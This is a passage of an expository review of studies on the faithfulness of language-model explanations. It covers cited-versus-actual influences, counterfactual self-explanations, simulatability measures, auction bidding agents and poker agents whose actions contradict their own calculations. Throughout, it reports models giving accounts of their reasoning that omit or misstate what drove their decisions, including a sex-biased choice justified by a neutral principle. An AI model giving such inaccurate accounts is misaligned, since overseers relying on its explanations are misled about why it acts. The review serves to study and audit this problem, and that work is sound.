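Claude 3.5 Sonnet did something similar on a medical question about a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental status on arrival had the largest effect on the model's answers (0.32), but its explanations never mentioned her mental status. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. Readers expect a medical explanation to mention vital signs, just as they expect a bidder to mention its budget.

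A model can score well and still leave out an important influence. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake-sale question because its answers depended on what the men were doing, which it always cited. But their wealth also had a considerable effect (0.28), and only 2% of its explanations cited it. For auctions, the measure would also need to record whether a factor raises or lowers the bid. An agent might write that it was bidding more because its rival was weak, when it actually bids less against weak rivals. The CE formula would count the rival as influential, and the explanations would cite it, so the mistake would not lower the score, though it would show up in a comparison of mean bids.

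Some newer models also cite facts that rarely change their decisions. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) reports an experiment that raised a probability the model had to consider. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged the increase in 92–97% of its rationales but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. The probability may still have influenced the model in the other cases, but not enough to change its choice between a few options. A bid is a more sensitive test because it can move by small amounts.

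### Training known reasons into a model

Another way to test explanations is to start with a model whose reasons the experimenter already knows. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between two condos. The options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. The character preferred the option with the higher total:

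w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Here a₁ to a₅ are the option's attributes on a common scale, and w₁ to w₅ are the character's weights. The models were trained on 50 choices per character but were not shown the weights. The weights could not be guessed from common sense either, since Macbeth, for example, was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

Plunkett and colleagues measured the weights the models had actually learned by having them make 50 new choices per character and fitting a logistic regression, which estimates how much each attribute affected the choice. The learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighed each attribute. The models could not see their earlier choices, so they could not infer their weights from them.

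The reported weights correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The same questions produced correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 in the original models, which had not learned these preferences. So the trained models' reports did not just reflect what most people would want.

Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested whether the training helped with 100 new characters, for whom the models had learned no preferences and had to judge for themselves what each character would like.

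| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in preferences, before practice | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained-in preferences, after practice | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The model's own preferences, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The model's own preferences, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of in people is about 0.80. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, which rises from 29% at 0.54 to 56% at 0.75. The reports therefore contain information, but even after practice they would be a poor guide to some of the weights.

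Plunkett and colleagues leave open how the models do this. The models may have some access to the process behind their choices, or learning the preferences may also have taught them to describe those preferences correctly.

The experiment also differs from bidding in that the models answered each choice with a single letter and no reasoning, and their reports described a general policy rather than the reasons for one past decision. A single weight would not describe the budget's effect on our bidder well if the budget affects its bids at 45 but not at 60 or above.

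### Asking the model what would have changed its answer

An experimenter could ask our bidder how small its budget would have to be before it bid less than 40, and then run the prompt with that budget. The model's answer, which researchers call a self-generated counterfactual explanation, is a prediction that this run can show to be wrong.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested such replies on small datasets that contained every combination of a few features. In one, the model had to judge from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. Each of seven models classified every case, so the researchers knew exactly where its answers changed. They then asked each model to alter a case so that its own answer would change, and presented it with the altered case in a new conversation.

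When the researchers asked for any change that would flip the answer, the models nearly always found one, but it was usually far too large. OpenAI's o3, asked to alter a house so that it would judge the price to be above $1.5 million, responded 46% of the time with the biggest house in the dataset, which had four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. When asked for the smallest change that would flip the answer, the models usually changed too little. On the income questions, the share of changes that flipped the answer fell from 97% to 36%. Across all three datasets, the models found the smallest sufficient change only 14.9% of the time.

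A bidder with the same weakness might say that it would have bid less with a budget of 5, which is true but useless. If the experimenter pressed it for the exact budget at which its bids would drop, it might say 58 but then bid the same as before when given 58.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues ruled out unstable answers and poor arithmetic as the main causes of failure. Of the changes that failed for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question, so the models' answers were stable enough to predict. And o3 made no mistakes when it had to pick the closest of several cases. The models more likely failed because they did not treat the task as one about themselves. In 30 reasoning traces from a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the researchers found no attempt by the model to predict its own answer. Telling it to do so raised its success rate only from 21.4%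 to 23.3%.

It is important that the test uses a new conversation. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked Llama 3.1 70B to revise a word problem about a box of sweets so that its answer would be 25. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and the model answered 26 when it solved the problem afresh. On maths problems like this, most models' revisions led them to the target answer less than 10% of the time. The success rate rose considerably when the earlier exchange stayed in the prompt, perhaps because the model could see which answer it was supposed to reach. An agent asked to confirm its own explanation in the same conversation might agree for the same reason.

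Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten Llama and Qwen models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that their own classification would change. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues had found no clear link between success and general ability. The difference may be due to the tasks. A model can often reverse its verdict on a film review by replacing a few emotive words, but for a house price it has to know roughly where its own threshold lies. Asking a bidder about its budget is more like the house-price task.

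Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model to name the evidence behind its answer before editing the text. The edits became smaller and more often targeted the words that human readers considered important, which made the explanations more plausible. But fewer of the edits changed the model's answer, so the explanations were less faithful.

Models' counterfactual explanations still often fail. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested six models on clinical questions and judged only 228 of their 900 counterfactuals (25.3%) valid. Of the 672 failures, 385 did not change the answer and 175 changed more of the case than necessary. Most of the rest were circular.

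The task is easier if the experimenter proposes the edit and the model only has to predict whether it would matter. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on such questions, using the results of their automated experiments as the correct answers. Both models improved substantially, including on types of prompt they had not trained on, but they became only about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, which was predicting their behaviour from the same transcripts. In a separate comparison, two smaller models trained on the same data each predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as its own. This suggests that the models had learned how a particular model tends to behave rather than how to introspect.

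### Scoring an explanation by what it helps a reader predict

A plan can help a reader predict how the bid responds to one fact and mislead them about another. Suppose a reader of our bidder's plan has to guess what it would bid if the rival's record were 10 lower. The agent wrote that the rival tends to stop around 40 and that it would bid 42 itself, so a sensible guess is 32, close to the invented average of 33. If the reader also guesses from the remark about the budget that a budget of 45 would lower the bid, and it does not, the remark has misled them.

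Mayne, Kang and colleagues turned this into a measure for 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The questions concerned matters such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave. Five other language models tried to predict the answer to a similar case, first without the original model's explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

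NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, so NSG is 30%. The models scored between 11% and 37%, so every model's explanations helped on average.

Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations made predictions worse, leading all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

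Mayne, Kang and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations were more useful than those of other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. They take this as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves, which seems to conflict with what Karvonen and colleagues found. But the outside models in Karvonen's study had trained on many examples of the target model's behaviour, and those in the study by Mayne, Kang and colleagues had not. A model may have information about its own habits that another model can also learn from enough examples.

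The same measure can serve as a training signal. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model for reasoning traces that let a reader predict its answer to an altered question. The training works as follows:

1. The researchers write a pair of prompts. In the simplest version, one contains a cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and the other does not.
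2. The model answers both prompts. Another language model then reads its reasoning and answer for the first prompt and predicts its answer to the second.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning so that the reader can predict correctly.
4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely.

The model can still rely on the cue, but its reasoning must mention the cue's influence when, and only when, the cue changes the answer. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, training raised the reader's detection rate for influenced answers from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

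Prediction accuracy rose much less, by about 2 points, when the altered question was a more general variation on the original, such as one asking for the least of something instead of the most. On some datasets, even this gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, while its reasoning revealed no more than before.

Training also did little for cues that argue against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. The score, which combines detection with avoiding false alarms, rose from 53% to 57% for these cues and from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer. This could be a problem for budgets, which usually give an agent a reason not to bid more. But Hase and Potts link the weakness to language models' trouble with negation, and a budget stated as a plain number may not cause it.

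Where the agent states its reasons also matters. Zhou and colleagues scored models by averaging two rates: how often they acknowledged a user's suggestion that had changed their answer, and how often they correctly left out one that had not. Guessing scores 0.50. A model trained to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning trace scored 0.74 on the trace but only 0.50 on the final answer, which is the part users see. Training the final statement directly, with labels from the removal test, raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 0.49 to 0.86. If an owner reads only the short rationale beside each bid, the agent would need this second kind of training.

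The training data would also have to cover the facts that matter in auctions. Zhou and colleagues found that training on user suggestions alone made a model's statements about other kinds of information less accurate, and Hase and Potts found no transfer between cues and more general changes to a question. An agent that has learned to report when a hint changed its answer may therefore still be wrong about how its budget affected its bid, unless its training includes prompts in which the budget changes.

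## Bids that contradict the profits the agent has just calculated

Counterfactual tests take many reruns, but a single transcript can be enough if the agent writes down the expected profit of every bid it could make, because a program can then check whether it chose the bid with the highest figure. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) ran this check on six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters: Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning (Phi-mini), three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, IBM's Granite 3.2 8B, and DeepSeek-8B, a Llama model trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1.

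The "budget" in the title is a limit on the number of tokens a model may write before it answers. The agents have no spending limit and see none of their rivals' history, so the results can't show whether an agent's statements about its money or its rivals are true.

### One menu worked by hand

Each prompt gives the agent its private value for an item and a menu of five or seven bids in random order, each with an estimated chance of winning. It also gives the formula for comparing them:

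expected profit = probability of winning × (value − bid)

Here is an invented menu for a bidder whose item is worth 50.

| Option | Bid | Chance of winning | Profit if it wins | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 0.80 | 8 | 6.40 |
| B | 30 | 0.20 | 20 | 4.00 |
| C | 46 | 0.95 | 4 | 3.80 |
| D | 40 | 0.70 | 10 | 7.00 |
| E | 36 | 0.45 | 14 | 6.30 |

The best choice is D. The highest bid, C, nearly always wins but has the lowest expected profit on the menu.

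Khaleti and colleagues built 216 menus from the closing prices of eBay auctions for Palm Pilots, Xbox consoles and Cartier watches, and another 216 from AuctionNet, a simulated advertising market. A bid's chance of winning was the share of past prices at or below it. They scored the choices on held-out auctions, as if the winner paid its own bid. Each model saw every menu in three orders, so it made 648 decisions per market.

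A calculator can solve this task exactly, which is why the researchers chose it. On the eBay menus, the calculator's choices earned an average of 98.1% of the best available profit, and random choices earned 71.1%. The models earned between 71.8% and 77.5% when they had to answer without any reasoning. The main measure is how much of the distance from there to the calculator a model covers when it reasons:

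gap recovered = (score with reasoning − score without) / (calculator's score − score without)

With 768 tokens of reasoning, for example, Phi-mini improved from 71.8% to 82.9%. It gained 11.1 of a possible 26.3 points, or 42% of the gap.

### Four causes of a wrong bid

In the main experiment, the researchers made each model write exactly 768 tokens of reasoning and then asked for its choice. On eBay, the models recovered between 42% and 85% of the gap. Two programs then searched the reasoning traces for the profit of each option and sorted the wrong answers by cause. Suppose a model chooses C from the invented menu. The four possible causes are:

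- Not reached: the tokens run out before the model has worked out the profit for D.
- Arithmetic: the model miscalculates, say by writing 6.00 for D, so that its own figures put A first.
- Cut off: the model has correctly put D ahead of A, B and C, but the tokens run out before it gets to E.
- Passed over: the model has worked out all five profits, D has the highest, and it still chooses C.

If more than one cause applies, the first on the list counts. The table gives each cause's percentage share of the remaining gap on eBay.

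| Model | Not reached | Arithmetic | Cut off | Passed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 2 | 5 | 44 | 48 |
| Phi-mini | 5 | 2 | 11 | 82 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15 | 0 | 63 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 | 4 | 39 | 23 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 3 | 59 | 18 |
| Granite-8B | 11 | 22 | 6 | 61 |

Arithmetic accounts for much of the gap only for Granite. Its share of Granite's gap could be as high as 45%, depending on how one treats profits that the programs could not match to the true values. Passing over would then account for 37%.

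A bid plainly contradicts the agent's calculations only when the agent has calculated the profit from every option and passes over the best one. A model that runs out of tokens before it gets to option E has not established that D is the best option, although D may still be the best choice based on the profits calculated so far. In one cut-off trace, Qwen3-4B had ranked option A first and was working on E when its tokens ran out. It answered C, the highest bid. When the researchers let the same trace continue, the model finished E and chose A.

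### How the experimenter asks for the answer

Phi-mini looks like the clearest case of an agent that reasons well and then does something else. Another program searched the traces for an explicit conclusion, such as a sentence naming the option with the highest expected profit, and found one in 60% of Phi-mini's. In those traces, the stated option was the best one 94% of the time, but the option recorded as the model's answer was the best only 55% of the time.

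Most of this mismatch came from how the researchers recorded the model's choice. Reasoning models write their reasoning in a separate block and close it with an end marker before they answer. After 768 tokens, the researchers asked for a single option letter without closing the block, and recorded the letter to which the model gave the highest probability. When they inserted the end marker before asking, Phi-mini's letter matched its stated conclusion in 95% of cases, up from 57%. The share of the gap it recovered rose from 42% to 84% on eBay and from 24% to 81% on AuctionNet.

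| Model | Gap recovered, block open | Gap recovered, block closed | Passed over, block open | Passed over, block closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 85% | 91% | 48% | 42% |
| Phi-mini | 42% | 84% | 82% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72% | 72% | 22% | 19% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66% | 77% | 23% | 7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72% | 86% | 18% | 5% |
| Granite-8B | 65% | 70% | 61% | 58% |

The last two columns are shares of the remaining gap, so they understate the change. For Phi-mini, passing over accounted for about 48% of the calculator's lead with the block open (82% of the remaining 58%) and about 10% with it closed. For the two larger Qwen models, the closed-block shares are too small to distinguish from zero. Granite hardly changed.

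The marker may not explain the whole difference, because Khaleti and colleagues also changed the wording of the request. In the open-block version, they told the model to use its reasoning and select the best option. In the closed-block version, they gave it the beginning of a sentence, "Final answer: Option", to complete. Both versions also required a letter, although they had originally told the model to finish with the amount of its bid. The 768 tokens of reasoning were the same in both versions, so a large part of the apparent contradiction came from the experimenters' changes, whichever of them mattered most.

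An agent in a real auction could have the same problem. If its program cut it off and asked for a bid while the reasoning block was still open, the agent would submit bids that contradicted its calculations, and the fix would be to change the program.

Other evaluations show how much results can depend on the way a model's answer is extracted from its output. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, compared several common extraction rules. On a difficult multiple-choice exam, Qwen3-14B scored 13.0% under the strictest rule and 65.2% under a more flexible one, because any response in which the rule found no answer counted as wrong. On an easier exam, the choice of rule changed which model came first. In poker, Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, found that an apparent mismatch of more than 20% between conclusions and actions fell below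 2% when the model put its conclusion in an explicit tag.

Jo and colleagues suggest giving the model its own output and asking for a short final answer. This raised Qwen3-14B's score to 72.6%, and human checkers preferred the new answer to the one extracted by rules when the two disagreed. But the new answer sometimes differs from the one the model explicitly stated, so a researcher studying such mismatches should keep both.

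### Letting the models finish

The token limit caused most of the remaining losses for DeepSeek-8B and the three Qwen models. When Khaleti and colleagues let the models stop on their own, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, these four recovered 99–100% of the gap on eBay, and Phi-mini recovered 91%. The four typically wrote between 980 and 1,390 tokens, which cost about a cent or less per decision, while the best bid on even the least valuable menu had an expected profit of $1.75.

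When the researchers asked Qwen3-8B to end its explanation with a list of every option's expected profit, the share of the gap it recovered at 768 tokens fell from 66% to 44%. Its longer lists did not fit within the limit.

Granite is different because it usually stops by itself after about 560 tokens. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, which it never reached, it recovered only 72% of the gap. Passing over, or calculating the right bid and then choosing another, accounted for 55% of what was left. Neither the limit nor the readout explains that. Of the six models, Granite gives the best evidence that an agent passes over the right bid under ordinary conditions.

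For the other models, the experiment also gives some evidence that the written reasoning produced the bids. These models did little better than chance when they answered straight from the prompt, so the prompt alone was not enough to produce both the calculations and the good choices. Their scores rose as they completed their lists. The four models whose scores fell most under the token limit chose correctly 84–89% of the time when they finished a list between 512 and 768 tokens. This timing roughly fits a result in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which found that models playing a grid-world game typically settled on a preferred move about halfway through their reasoning.

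Still, a longer trace gives a model more computation as well as more written figures. To show that a particular figure mattered, the researchers would have had to change it, for example from 7.00 to 5.00 for option D, and see whether the model switched to A.

### A lean towards the highest bid

On eBay, 40–48% of the wrong answers from DeepSeek-8B and the Qwen models were the highest bid on the menu, compared with about 18% if the models had picked wrong options at random. The order of the options does not explain this, because with position held fixed, the odds of choosing the highest bid were 3.9 times those of choosing another wrong option, on both eBay and AuctionNet.

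The lean toward the highest bid also appeared when the researchers closed the reasoning block. For Phi-mini, it became visible only in that condition, where the highest bid's share of its wrong answers rose from 22% to 42%. Granite showed almost no lean on eBay, where the highest bid made up 20% of its wrong answers, compared with 17% expected by chance.

At 768 tokens, wrong answers cost the bidders 7–17% of the profit that the calculator's bids would have earned. For DeepSeek-8B and the Qwen models, more than half of this loss came from choosing the highest bid.

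Khaleti and colleagues compare the lean towards higher bids to a preference for the option most likely to win, even at the expense of profit. If they are right, the bids depend on something that the written comparison of profits leaves out. But the highest bid on these menus always had the best chance of winning, so the models may instead have favoured the largest number. An auction for a building contract, in which the lowest offer wins, would separate the two explanations.

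### Checking bids against the agent's own figures

Khaleti and colleagues also used this mismatch to audit bids. A program reads the profit the agent has written for each option and flags the bid if it isn't the option with the highest profit. In their tests, the calculator's bid then replaced every flagged bid.

On eBay, this raised the share of the gap recovered at 768 tokens from 42–85% to 84–100%, and the settings chosen on eBay worked equally well on AuctionNet. The audit flagged 18–57% of bids, depending on the model. Between 58% and 89% of the flagged bids were wrong, and the audit caught 53–88% of all wrong bids. It was still useful with the reasoning block closed, when it flagged 15–33% of bids.

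An operator who can check only some bids would do better with this audit than by checking the bids the model was least sure of. When the researchers flagged a fifth of all bids, they recovered on average 89% of the gap using the audit, 81% by picking the bids with the lowest letter probabilities, and 74% by picking at random.

In response to the objection that a calculator could do the bidding instead, Khaleti and colleagues say that real bidding agents also weigh things the calculator cannot, such as brand goals, and that a company using another firm's agent may be able to read its reasoning but not replace the agent. Flagging a bid requires only the trace. The recovery figures, however, apply only if the reviewer replaces each flagged bid with the calculator's choice, and they exclude the cost of the review.

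The audit checks whether a bid agrees with the model's reasoning, but not whether the reasoning caused the bid. It also passes a bid based on a miscalculation if the bid follows from the wrong figure. This may be why Granite, which made the most arithmetic errors, reached only 84% with the audit, while the other models reached 96–100%.

### Knowing and doing

Researchers say a model has a knowing-doing gap when it works out what to do and then does something else. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports a large gap in Gemma 2 27B, an older open model from Google.

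The model played a game with several coloured buttons. Each button pays a random reward around a fixed average that the player doesn't know, and the player has 50 presses to earn as much as possible. The researchers told the model to follow a standard rule called UCB (for upper confidence bound), which scores each button and presses the one with the highest score. The model wrote the rule as

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

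where t is the total number of presses and n is the number for that button. The second term is larger for buttons the player has rarely pressed and infinite for those it has never pressed. The rule therefore tries every button once before repeating any.

In one printed response, the model had pressed blue four times, green seven times and no other button. It gave blue a score of 1.17, green 1.47 and every untried button infinity. It then wrote that green had the highest score, and pressed green. Blue and green should both have scored about 1.6, but the untried buttons would still have ranked first. The model's conclusion contradicted its scores, but a check that compared only the conclusion with the action would have found nothing wrong, because those two matched.

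Schmied and colleagues ran 64 such games and counted the model's reasoning as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button. 87% of the reasoning was correct, yet in those cases the model pressed the highest-scoring button only 21% of the time. It pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time. The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%, and its appendix gives 89% instead of 87%, but the gap between reasoning and action is large whichever figures are used.

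The problem may be a reluctance to explore rather than a general failure to act on calculations. When the researchers made the model try every button at the start, it played almost as well as UCB.

They then trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 with reinforcement learning, which made reasoning and actions that led to higher rewards more likely. Both models' rewards moved closer to what they would have earned by always pressing the best button. With ten buttons, the share that the smaller model tried rose by 12 percentage points. It also became less likely to repeat its most frequent action. In histories with up to ten repetitions of an action, the most frequent button's share of presses fell from 70% to 35%. Adding a reward for each new button during training raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%.

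Schmied and colleagues conclude that the training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they report a comparison of reasoning with actions only for the untrained 27-billion-parameter model. The trained models explored more and earned more, but these results don't show whether those models followed their own calculations more often.

*PaperGuide* (2026) later used a three-button version of the test to compare Qwen 2.5 7B with a model of the same size trained to read research papers. When their reasoning was correct, Qwen chose the right button 41.6% of the time and the trained model 50.3%. But both models reasoned correctly in fewer than 17% of steps, so most of their failures were in the reasoning, before they chose a button.

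Models that reason at length seem to act on their own judgments more consistently. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models recognise that a task needs an external tool and whether they then use one. It takes the share of cases in which a model judges correctly but acts wrongly and subtracts the share in which it judges wrongly but acts correctly. The difference was 42.58 percentage points for the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B and 1.96 for the reasoning version. A difference near zero does not prove that mismatches are rare, because the two kinds could cancel out.

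Even recent models can identify a problem correctly and still respond badly. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) put Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 in charge of an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. The agents had to explain every order, and in doing so they named 84–88% of the hidden problems, such as a congested port, usually in the week the problem began. Yet DeepSeek and Grok did worse on average than a simple reordering rule that ignored all warning signs.

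The agents ran out of stock in 24–34% of the weeks in which they had correctly named a problem, but in only 11–19% of the problem weeks they had missed. Deb and Krishnan explain that the worst problems are easier to notice and also more likely to make the agents run out of stock.

The agents could also overreact. In one run, DeepSeek correctly diagnosed a canal closure that lasted two weeks, but it ordered 80 more units when it already had 117 on the way and was selling about 20 a week. The order was a costly mistake, but it did not contradict the diagnosis, because an agent cannot work out how many units to order just from knowing that the canal is closed.

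## Poker decisions checked against the agent's own odds

In poker, a simple rule can turn two numbers into an action, so a program can check whether a player's decision follows from the numbers it wrote down. In a single-author preprint, Wang used this to test separately whether an agent's stated conclusion follows from its reasoning and whether its action matches that conclusion.

Wang simulated four-player Texas Hold'em with the same model in every seat. The three models tested were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner. Every player started each hand with 10,000 chips, so losses in one hand did not affect the next.

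### Equity, pot odds and the rule

In Texas Hold'em, each player holds two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with the rest of the table. Players can fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet) or raise the bet. If there is no bet to match, they can check (stay in without betting).

A player's equity is their chance of winning the pot if the hand is played to the end. Pot odds measure the price of calling:

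pot odds = cost of calling / (pot + cost of calling)

Suppose the pot holds 50 chips and calling costs 10, so the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. If we ignore later bets, a player with equity E who calls wins 50 chips with probability E and loses 10 otherwise. The average result is 50E − 10(1 − E) = 60E − 10, which is positive when E is above 0.167. Calling therefore beats folding when equity exceeds the pot odds.

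For the main diagnostic test, Wang's prompt required four labelled lines before the action. One of the logged hands shows how Haiku filled them in:

| Line | What the prompt asks for | Haiku's entry |
|---|---|---|
| EQUITY | An estimate from 0 to 1 | 0.42 |
| POT_ODDS | The pot odds, from 0 to 1 | 0.167 |
| RULE | Fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, otherwise call | The same rule |
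| DECISION | Fold, check, call or raise | Call |

Under the rule it had just written, Haiku should have raised with any equity above 0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217. It estimated its equity at 0.42, nearly double that, but wrote that calling was profitable and raising was "not justified given the hand's marginal strength against multiple opponents." Haiku was right that calling beat folding, since calling 10 chips into a pot of 50 would earn 60 × 0.42 − 10 = 15.2 chips on average. But its decision not to raise contradicted its own rule, much as some bidding agents passed over the best bid on their own lists.

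### Whether the action matches the announced decision

Wang used two programs to measure the mismatch between stated conclusions and actions. One inferred the conclusion from phrases in the free text, such as "should raise" or "best to call", and the other read it from the DECISION line.

| Model | Mismatch, free text | Responses read | Mismatch, DECISION line | Responses read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
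| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | – | 0.7% | 1.4% | 62% |

Most of the apparent mismatch in the first column came from the program that read the text. Agents often mention several actions before choosing one, and the program kept the last phrase it recognised. If an agent wrote "I should raise here, though with a weaker hand it would be best to call" and then raised, the program would record a call and report a mismatch. DeepSeek keeps its reasoning in a separate field, so the program found a conclusion in only three of its answers, too few to calculate a rate.

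The comparison is cleanest for Gemini, because the published confidence intervals are consistent with both of its figures coming from the same 470 or so decisions. For Haiku, the intervals imply that the 26.4% comes from about 200 decisions and the 0.7% from about 2,000, so the two figures must come from different sets of responses. DeepSeek's 1.4% excludes the 38% of responses that had no DECISION line, where mismatches may have been more common.

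The low rates are also easy to achieve, because the agent writes its action almost immediately after the DECISION line and only has to repeat the word. They show that the game program received the action the agent had announced, but not that the agent's reasoning produced it.

An earlier study, *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), reported a gap between knowing and doing. In its example, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, held a three and a ten, reasoned that it should fold, and then raised. GPT-4.1-mini scored 20 reasoning traces per model for consistency between reasoning and action, on a scale from 0 to 2, and the models averaged between 1.53 and 1.88. A single score cannot show whether the conclusion failed to follow from the reasoning or the action failed to match the conclusion.

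The scores also suggest that the small model, Qwen2.5-3B, had more trouble getting the facts right than being consistent. In both games tested, it scored at least 1.53 for consistency but at most 0.30 for getting the facts right.

The choice of measuring program affects results outside poker too. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) used three automatic methods to judge whether 10,276 reasoning traces acknowledged a planted hint that had changed the model's answer. A search for set phrases counted 74.4% of the traces as faithful. Adding a panel of language models to judge the traces that the search had missed raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, judging all the traces by itself, counted 69.7% as faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve models under the second method and seventh under the third.

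These disagreements differ from the parsing errors in poker. When an agent has written "raise" on its DECISION line, a program that records "call" is wrong. In Young's study, the phrase search looked for any mention of the hint, while Sonnet was used to classify whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. A trace can mention a hint without relying on it, so both methods may be right even when their results differ.

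### Where Haiku's errors came from

To grade the decisions, Wang estimated each hand's equity from 500 random simulations and applied nearly the same rule that the agents had to write out. Haiku chose the resulting reference action in 62.1% of the 1,928 decisions with readable lines. Of the 731 errors, 653 had all four lines, and Wang sorted these into three groups:

- **Bad inputs (37.8%).** Haiku's stated equity was more than 0.15 away from the simulated figure.
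- **Misapplied rules (33.4%).** The inputs were reasonable and the rule was correct, but the decision did not follow from them.
- **Borderline cases (28.8%).** The hand was close to a threshold between two actions.

Bad inputs are not evidence that Haiku misreported its reasons. If a player overestimates its equity, raises because of that estimate, and says so, its stated reason is accurate even though the estimate is wrong. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for judging reasoning traces, likewise instructs its judge that a trace can contain factual errors and still be faithful.

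The boundaries between the groups are rough. If the pot odds and the simulated equity were both 0.30, the reference action would be to call. An agent that estimated its equity at 0.42 would have to raise under its own rule, but its estimate would not count as a bad input because it was off by only 0.12. The simulations also have a standard error of about 0.02, which matters when the thresholds are only 0.05 apart.

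DeepSeek misapplied the rule far less often, in only 8% of its interpretable errors, perhaps because it could compare the numbers in its separate reasoning before writing the four lines.

Wang says the breakdown of errors does not depend on the reference policy, because the test compares an agent's decision with the agent's own numbers and rule. That is true of any single hand. For example, Haiku's call with an equity of 0.42 contradicts its written rule whether or not the rule is good poker. The mismatch rates between the DECISION line and the action do not depend on the policy either.

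The percentages depend on the policy because it determined which decisions counted as errors, and Wang sorted only the errors. If Haiku had written the same four lines but the simulated equity had been 0.20, the reference action would have been to call, and the decision would have counted as correct even though it broke Haiku's stated rule. The 62.1% depends on the policy even more directly because it measures agreement with it. The policy ignores later betting and what rivals' bets suggest about their cards, so a stronger player might well score lower.

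The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how often agents misapply the rule, with 65% of erroneous decisions in its conclusion and 33.4% in its detailed results. The 33.4% matches the published count of 218 misapplications among 653 errors. The conclusion also states that putting the rule in the prompt does not help.

### Too cautious, or too few chances to be bold

All but one of Haiku's 218 misapplications were too cautious, with Haiku calling, checking or folding when the rule required a raise. Its stated equity in these cases was well above the threshold for raising, by 0.19 on average. Wang argues that a model unable to compare two numbers would make mistakes in both directions.

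But the rule explains some of this. When it requires a raise, every other choice is more cautious, so any mistake counts as risk-averse. An agent can only make a bold mistake when the rule requires a fold or a call. Suppose the rule required a raise in 900 decisions and a fold in 100, and the agent broke it at random a tenth of the time. It would make 90 cautious mistakes and 10 bold ones, so 90% of its mistakes would look risk-averse even though it had no preference for caution.

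The rule very often requires a raise. If nobody has bet, calling costs nothing and the pot odds are 0, so a player following the rule must raise with any equity above 0.05. An average hand against three opponents has an equity of 0.25. A player who estimated its equity at 0.24 and checked would break the rule by 0.19, the same as Haiku's average, but few poker players would call that a failure of reasoning. The count of misapplications includes checks, though the paper does not give their share.

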